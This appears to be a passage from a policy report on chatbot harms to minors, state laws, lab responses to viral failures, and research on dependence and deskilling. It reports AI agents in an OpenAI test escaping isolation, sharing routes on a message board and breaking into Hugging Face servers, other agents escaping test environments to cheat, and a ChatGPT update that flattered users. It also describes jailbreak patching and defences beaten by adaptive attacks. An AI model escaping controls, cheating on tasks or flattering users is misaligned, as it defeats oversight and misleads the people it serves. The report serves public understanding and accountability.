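Safeguards for minors also depend on knowing who is a minor. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is a minor from their stated age, the age of their account, when they use it and what they talk about. Character.AI uses the characters a user chooses to talk to, along with other data, according to Feedbagel's *Character.AI Implements Age Restrictions, Banning Users Under 18 from AI Character Chats*.

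Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's age prediction with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about topics like middle school and puberty, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never moved an account into the teenage version. A week may be too short for the system to reach a decision, and OpenAI has to avoid putting large numbers of adults in the teenage version by mistake, but users who say they are 13 are not difficult to classify.

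#### Dependence and schoolwork

OpenAI did include measures against diffuse harms in its teenage version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also has reminders to take breaks and a Study mode that gives hints instead of answers.

These measures achieved little in the tests. Common Sense Media used 168 prompts to test whether the chatbot behaved like a friend, and most replies were similar before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, the chatbot replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It did, however, consistently refuse explicit romantic and sexual roleplay.

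Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split into several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single conversation, so a teenager who has many short conversations throughout the day would not see them.

The schoolwork feature was equally easy to avoid. When a teenager asked ChatGPT to do an assignment with Study mode off, it did the assignment in all 80 trials, though it usually suggested Study mode first. Before the launch, it did the assignment about 80% of the time. OpenAI says it wants teenagers to have some choice in how they learn, which is reasonable, but the students most at risk of losing skills are probably those who will choose to be given the answer.

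Common Sense Media campaigns as well as testing chatbots, and it wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT for now. It gave OpenAI a draft to check for factual errors, and its report also covers what worked. But it didn't measure how closely its testers agreed when scoring replies, so small differences between the two rounds may not be meaningful.

### What governments did

The US government has mostly asked companies for information. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into how AI companions affect young people. It ordered seven chatbot companies to provide information, according to AI CERTs. The inquiry could give regulators figures that the companies don't publish, but it doesn't itself make the chatbots safer. In November 2026 still no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harms to children, as Americans for Responsible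 Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out.

#### The first state laws

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to have a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content and referring users in crisis to help. For minors, it also requires reminders to take breaks and a block on sexually explicit material. LegiList dates the bill to 30 January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and before Raine died, so the Raine case can't have prompted it. Governor Newsom signed the bill seven weeks after the Raine lawsuit, which may have helped it pass.

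SB 243 also requires companies to report each year, from July 2027, to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The reports will include the number of times a company referred users to crisis services. Like other raw counts, that number will be hard to interpret without data on total use, and it won't measure dependence.

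New York's law on AI companions, which covers adults as well as minors, took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Companies must also remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person.

#### Adam's Law

California's second law, SB 1119, goes much further. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, after it passed the state Senate by 39 to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. Its official name is Adam's Law, after Raine, and his parents supported it. The full text, carried by GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets these defaults for under-18s, which only a parent can change:

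- one hour in a single session and two hours a day
- no push notifications
- no memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and 17

Under the measure's text, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is looser than CalMatters' report that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat. The company does have to tell a parent, if practicable, once it knows that the child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

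The law also covers dependence. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, flattering the child excessively, claiming a special relationship or discouraging breaks. These rules apply to every child who uses the product, including those who have never mentioned suicide. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote the bill, said that Raine's case "is not an edge case; it is a warning", and that companies design these platforms to create dependency, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026). Legislators used a visible harm, Raine's death, to pass rules about a diffuse one, dependence, as the weak claim would predict.

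Like the New Mexico fine against Meta, the penalties grow with the scale of the harm. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a negligent design affected 100,000 children, the maximum would be $500 million, and prosecutors wouldn't have to show that any particular child had been injured. Families can also sue, but only over actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

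The main duties do not begin until July 2027, more than two years after Raine's death, and companies have until 2029 to complete their first independent audit. Companies with revenue below $500 million, which probably include the makers of most specialised companion apps, are exempt from audits until 2032.

OpenAI supported the law. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, praised its requirements for age checks, risk assessments and audits, and presented ChatGPT for Teens as an example of this approach. The company's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. By August 2026 OpenAI had already built many of the required features, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a competitor without them.

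#### Lawsuits by states and families

On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, the approach that had worked against Meta. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that they accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and pretends to be compassionate. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents or friends.

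OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them. It wants rules that apply to the whole industry instead of one company. It also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This is reassuring about the typical user, but the average would still be under 15 minutes if one teenager in 50 spent five hours a day on it and the rest spent nine minutes.

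Private lawsuits now also cover harms other than death. Two days after the states sued, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases against OpenAI. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. According to the complaint, he had no history of mental illness. The other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived and allege that months of manipulation by the chatbot led to psychosis, from which they are recovering. Lawyers expect all three cases to join a group of similar ones before a court in San Francisco.

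Lawsuits are less useful against a company that can't pay, as Shavell's model implies. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. A new owner may keep using the technology without owing the families anything.

### Who the measures leave out

Adults get much less protection than children. In California, SB 243's crisis procedure still covers them, but Adam's Law gives them no time limits and no protection from flattery or emotional reliance. A company can skip the law's age checks by applying the children's protections to all its users, but one whose adult customers enjoy long conversations is unlikely to do so. Character.AI's ban also leaves out adults, and a critic quoted by Fortune (2025) objected that it left in place the design features that foster dependence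 in both adults and children.

This gap between adults and children is weak evidence that visibility decides what gets fixed. Families have also blamed chatbots for the deaths of adults. Legislators have an independent reason to treat adults differently, because adults are entitled to make choices that others think are bad for them. A two-hour limit for a 40-year-old would face much stronger objections than one for a child, however well known the harm was.

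Harm without a crisis tests the claim better, because companies and legislators could have addressed it among children without meeting that objection. They have mostly written rules that have had little effect so far. OpenAI's rules against dependence barely changed how ChatGPT replied, and California's don't apply until July 2027. Even then, the law requires companies to assess psychological harms only if they are severe. A 17-year-old who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening and gradually stops seeing her friends would be within the time limit and would not set off an alert. Her family would have no grounds to sue unless she became seriously distressed.

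## How labs respond to viral jailbreaks and other public model failures

A viral jailbreak or an offensive reply often brings an AI company bad publicity without a lawsuit, unlike the chatbot deaths. In the best-known cases, companies mostly acted within days, but the first fix often stopped only the behaviour that people were sharing and left its cause in place. Some notorious failures did the company very little harm.

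### Blocking a prompt and repairing a weakness

When a prompt that gets a chatbot to give instructions it should refuse goes viral, the developer's quickest response is to block that prompt. The developer can add a filter that looks for the prompt's wording, or add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. This may take only hours, and it stops people who copy and paste the original. But the model itself hasn't changed, so a different wording may get the same answer, and there are far too many possible wordings to block one by one.

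Retraining can fix the underlying weakness. The developer collects many versions of the attack, including some that nobody has posted, and trains the model to refuse them all. The model will also resist some new attacks if it learns what these versions have in common, rather than only their surface features. Otherwise, retraining does little more than a longer blocklist would. Retraining is also slower than adding to a blocklist, and it can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble the attack.

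The developer can also add a classifier, a separate model that checks users' messages or the chatbot's replies. A classifier that checks replies can block a dangerous one however the user obtained it. But classifiers also raise false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million messages are dangerous, and a classifier catches all of them but also blocks one in a thousand harmless messages. It would block about 10,000 harmless messages. That many false alarms may be justified to prevent biological misuse, but few companies would accept them to prevent rudeness.

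General robustness seems to have improved. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the time its testers needed to break safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The testers still broke the safeguards of every system they tried.

Developers' own results can make a defence look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) examined 12 defences, most of which had stopped almost all attacks in their developers' original tests. Attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them over 90% of the time. A fixed list of old jailbreaks is therefore a weak test, because a developer can pass it by patching each item. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attacks that run over several messages as well as static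 ones, which should better show how well a model resists a persistent user.

### Five public failures

| Failure | Time to first fix | First fix | Did the company repair the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostile replies, February 2023 | About ten days after launch | Limit on conversation length | No |
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Two days after full release | New system prompt | Partly, by restoring an earlier version |
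| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | 16 hours | Pause in replies | Partly, by removing old instructions |
| Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025 | About two weeks | Image tools for paying users only | No, problems remained in June 2026 |
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Three days after the victim disclosed it | Halt to the test | Partly, with new training and monitoring |

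Microsoft's Bing Chat, an early combination of chatbot and search engine, was just over a week old when Prakash (2023) described reports of angry and fearful replies, including one in which it claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" because the user was a journalist. Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. It said long sessions tended to confuse the model, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*.

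The limits were a reasonable emergency measure because they kept users away from the conditions that produced the strange replies. But they didn't make the model better at long conversations, and they cut off people who were using those conversations productively. Five days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six exchanges per session and 60 a day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*.

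#### Flattery that passed the tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they proposed. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how an update made a model flatter users more. During training, the model writes replies, receives scores for them and learns to write more of the kind that score well. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

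A few expert testers had warned OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. But the model did well on standard tests, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and no pre-launch test measured flattery. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this error, because the company could measure whether users were pleased much more easily than whether the model was good for them.

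OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o the next day. Nobody had sued, so legal risk doesn't easily explain why it acted so quickly. The complaints gave the company useful information as well as bad publicity, and the fix was easy because it had a replacement ready.

The rollback reversed the sudden change but not any flattery that was already there. Adam Raine had died about two weeks before the update, and his parents' lawsuit concerns earlier versions of the same model. OpenAI admitted that it had been discussing GPT-4o's flattery for some time, and that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its pre-launch checks. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. The embarrassment that weekend thus drew attention to flattery's more gradual, diffuse effect on what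 users believe.

#### Two explanations for Grok's posts

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network X. Burke (2025) reported in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* that Grok posted antisemitic comments in July 2025, some praising Hitler, and that xAI began deleting them. The company blamed a code change that had accidentally brought back old instructions. The instructions had been live for 16 hours when xAI paused Grok's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

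According to The Decoder, the old instructions led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones, and told it not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. xAI removed those instructions and published the new system prompt. Removing them was a proper fix if they were the only cause.

Musk's own comments suggest that changing Grok's system prompt wasn't enough. Maginative quotes him as writing on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix the model's political extremes this way, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The computer scientist Talia Ringer had already called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" and expected a real fix to require retraining, according to *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, a news story carried by Value The Markets.

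xAI had also been through something similar two months earlier, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. It blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, tightened control over such changes and promised to monitor Grok constantly. Those measures didn't prevent the next failure, which came from a different part of the code.

#### The images that stayed available

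In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok then published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to estimates reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). It also published sexualised images of children.

xAI took much longer to deal with this than with the antisemitic posts, although anyone on X could see both. It first limited the image tools to paying users. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Two days later xAI restricted image editing for everyone, which Reuters' *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk’s climbdown* (2026) called a U-turn. Pressure from governments seems to have achieved what two weeks of public disgust had not.

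xAI's new restrictions applied first to images that everyone could see. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that they reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok Assistant, another way of using the chatbot on X. The next morning, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear.

In June 2026 WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. xAI removed the links the reporters had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), but this did not address similar images that nobody had reported. The following month the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

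The deeper cause may have been how little the company invested in safety. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports to the EU, and that in one it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Her article is an opinion piece by a critic of the company, but if the staffing figure is right, adding another filter was unlikely to be enough.

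### When AI agents caused the failure

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, began when OpenAI tested the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Some of the test problems were too hard for the agents, and some agents looked for the answers online. They got around the controls meant to isolate them, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's servers. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

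OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company missed a chance to prevent the incident. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, so they treated the outage as an ordinary security problem. Staff blocked one known route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the affected service by 8 July. Blocking one route was the same mistake as blocking a single jailbreak prompt, except that here the agents themselves searched for the next one. They found another way onto the internet on 8 July and set up a new message board. Three days later they were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

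Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July, and two days later it announced that its models had carried out the attack. Other AI executives demanded details, and OpenAI promised a technical report, according to Fortune (2026).

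In the report, published in August, OpenAI examined the causes and found that training had rewarded some kinds of cheating and that agents rarely gave up. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 test problems, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems discussed on the message board. The company is now training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

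OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It already had software that read many models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't run it on this test. OpenAI calculates that the version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, use tools in tests or in trial-and-error training. In a later test, adding safeguards in the form of ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

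This is the most thorough of the five responses, and an expensive one, since OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI had reasons to act besides the publicity. The agents had also taken over part of its own research network, and the company says it was preparing for a more capable model.

OpenAI had recently acted without a public failure to prompt it. After staff saw an internal model misbehave, the company took it offline for further testing, even though this slowed the staff's work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the decision but warned that a company that patches one marginal problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb".

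Other companies' agents have misbehaved in similar ways. The Decoder reports that, according to the research group METR, Anthropic has described agents that escaped their isolated test environments to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. It wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. That would help with failures that never become news, provided the companies notice them.

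### What makes a public failure costly

On 14 July 2025, six days after xAI paused Grok's replies, the company announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received awards the same day. The Pentagon had presumably been planning these awards for some time, and the Grok scandal didn't stop it from including xAI.

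Much the same happened in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, at the height of the outcry over sexualised images, that Grok would join the Pentagon's network (Toropin and Klepper, 2026, *Pentagon embraces Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*). A version of Grok went live on the department's AI platform on 31 August. The platform already had 1.7 million users (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

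Anthropic was missing from that launch. It had asked the Pentagon not to use its technology for autonomous weapons or surveillance, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A judge later ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon evidently cared more about a supplier's limits on military use than about what the supplier's chatbot had posted in public.

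In terms of the expected-cost model, Grok's posts were widely noticed and people knew which company had made the chatbot, but the penalty was small. A larger penalty requires someone with both the power to hurt the company and a reason to use it. Offended users could leave X, but the Pentagon probably had less reason to act because it was buying a separate version of Grok for work such as market research and logistics. Antisemitic speech is mostly legal in the United States, so regulators there had little to enforce. Sexualised images of children are illegal in most countries, which helps explain why governments moved faster in January.

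Breaking the law doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows the case still open in October, nine months after it began, with no finding against X. During the investigation, Ofcom also noticed that some accounts could reach pornography without an age check. X closed the gap as soon as Ofcom raised it, though no scandal had prompted the fix.

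OpenAI may have to pay more for what its agents did, though not to Hugging Face, their main victim. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. But the states that sued OpenAI in October also accused it of creating "cyberhacking agents", according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states can seek penalties whether or not Hugging Face wants any.

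The EU's investigation of X was also undecided in early December 2026, when a new ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs another rule when it hasn't enforced the ones it has. She worries that if regulators can't impose consequences over child abuse images, where the law is clearest, they will struggle even more with disinformation and addictive design.

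## What is known and done about dependence and epistemic degradation

Researchers have begun to measure what chatbots do to people's relationships, skills and beliefs. Most of the effects they have found are small or uncertain, and some results favour AI. Companies and governments have still taken several steps against emotional dependence, many of them after the first deaths linked to chatbots. They have done less about epistemic degradation, and have mostly addressed wrong or biased answers, which outsiders can test one at a time.

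### Emotional dependence

The best-known experiment is a trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak with a neutral ChatGPT voice or speak with a more expressive one. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups. According to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers preregistered their main questions and paid each participant $100.

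The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also up to 0.11 points less emotionally dependent, on a scale from 1 to 5. These advantages faded among people who used the chatbot more each day.

More worryingly, the heaviest users finished the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so usage time wasn't randomised, and people whose friendships were already going badly might have turned to ChatGPT more.

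The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, which Fang and colleagues say could be due to holidays or the season. The average participant used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

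*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did have a comparison group. Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for three weeks or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

This is reassuring only about large effects. A simple comparison of two groups that size will usually miss any effect below about 0.3 standard deviations, and Facebook's estimated effect on college students' mental health was less than a third of that.

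Other results are mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained use of AI companions predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some studies that link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, some in which chatbots made people less lonely, and some that found no measurable effect. It suggests that the effect depends on the user, the chatbot's design and how people use it. If so, an average effect near zero could hide a group of users who are getting much worse.

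#### How many people?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a rough idea of how large that group might be. It estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Another 0.15% figure covers users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so each estimate comes to:

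800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week

The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a yearly total either, because many of the same people probably appear week after week.

The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one unaffected user in a thousand, it would flag about 800,000 people by mistake, equal to two-thirds of its estimate. It will also miss some people who are attached. OpenAI acknowledges both problems and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

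Signs of attachment don't prove harm, and OpenAI has no comparable figure for how attached these people would be to something else if ChatGPT didn't exist. The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the suicidal thoughts its users mention, and having something to talk to may have kept some of them alive.

### Lost skills and weaker reasoning

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. The loss matters more when the tool replacing the skill might fail, or when people need the skill to notice that the tool is wrong.

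#### Doctors

Some of the most discussed evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 study, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their hospitals gave them software that highlights adenomas, growths that can become cancer, but it was available only on some days. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*.

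That would be a large loss of skill in a very short time. But the study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since tested it in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software, and counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

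| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group got significantly worse once the software was gone. The less experienced doctors' results look better afterwards than before, but the difference nearly disappears after allowing for which doctor did each colonoscopy, since some of these doctors did only a few in the last phase.

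The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The studies also differed slightly in that the Norwegian doctors stopped using the software completely, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between days with it and days without it. The Polish doctors may have become less attentive on the days without it, rather than less skilled.

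Deskilling also has to be weighed against AI's benefits. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, similar software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. A hospital that removed these tools to protect its doctors' skills would probably miss more disease.

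Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

#### Fractions and code

Short experiments give more direct evidence on ordinary chatbot use. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then took it away without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of these last three problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

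Part of this gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the earlier problems, but someone with the assistant could pass that test by copying answers. The AI group therefore kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second experiment avoided this flaw by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

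The better experiment found a smaller effect. Participants' pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, and the effect appeared after about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens over years. The effect might build up, or people might only need a few minutes to get back into practice.

People who mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had no assistant. This suggests that how people used the assistant mattered, but they chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with. However, the groups did about equally well beforehand.

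Anthropic found a similar problem among programmers in a randomised trial. In the trial, 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz on what they had learned. According to Scientific American, those who had an AI assistant averaged 50%, and those who didn't averaged 67%. The AI group did particularly badly at finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

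Surveys add little to this. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, found that students who trusted and routinely used AI reported less reflection and critical thinking in their courses. But the 299 students described their own habits, and students who dislike thinking hard may use AI more. Students who were confident with computers were more prone to the problem, and experience with AI didn't protect them, which is still useful to know when designing a warning.

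### What people believe

Researchers studying epistemic degradation have mostly measured what chatbots write, which is easier to study than what their users come to believe.

#### Accuracy

In a 2025 study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major errors of fact. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says that assistants misrepresented the news in every language and country tested.

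The EBU and BBC compared the BBC's results alone with those of an earlier BBC study and found that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%.

More recent tests have produced conflicting results. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test in which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims, even after it had published articles correcting them.

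The comparison with search engines matters because a chatbot that is sometimes wrong can still leave people better informed if they would otherwise have read something worse. Counting the chatbot's errors is therefore not enough to show whether people's beliefs are becoming less accurate.

#### Distorted beliefs

Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring effects on users by looking at real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, they found a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's picture of reality. That would be 76,000 conversations a day at their illustrative volume of 100 million. In these conversations, Claude often agreed enthusiastically with something the user already believed, such as that strangers were watching them, and the user then built on its agreement. Claude rarely made things up.

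In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted on one. Some people ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Sharma and colleagues think the real number is higher, because people seldom come back to tell a chatbot that it misled them. But they used a language model to label the conversations, and even a low error rate could distort a figure this small.

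About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software. Among conversations that users had rated, the risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were leaving ratings. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't track changes in a person's judgement over months.

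#### Sameness

If millions of people use the same few models to write, their writing and perhaps their opinions could become more alike. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use AI. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among heavy AI users. But people chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may already have had weaker opinions.

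Their second test avoids this problem. They took 86 students' essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed, and asked three models to revise them. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning more than the students' own revisions had, and pushed the essays in a similar direction. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", and Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the claim, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

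It is much harder to show that AI has made public discussion more uniform. Researchers often convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how similar the lists are. An earlier study by Fengming Liu used this method on two political Reddit forums and found that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT's release.

Liu and Shu (2026) have since shown, in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, that this result was mostly an error because the method mainly measured comment length. When they cut the same comments to different lengths, the score changed by eight times as much as the supposed effect of ChatGPT. When they replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any connection to politics or date, 81% of the original difference between conservatives and liberals remained. A similar effect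 on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange came entirely from length, because people had started to write longer answers.

By a corrected measure, conservatives and liberals on the two forums grew more alike between 2019 and 2022, but this convergence stopped before ChatGPT appeared. This doesn't refute experiments in which AI help made people's stories more alike, since those compare people writing at the same time under controlled conditions. But this kind of score is not yet enough evidence to claim that AI has made online debate more uniform.

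### What companies and governments have done

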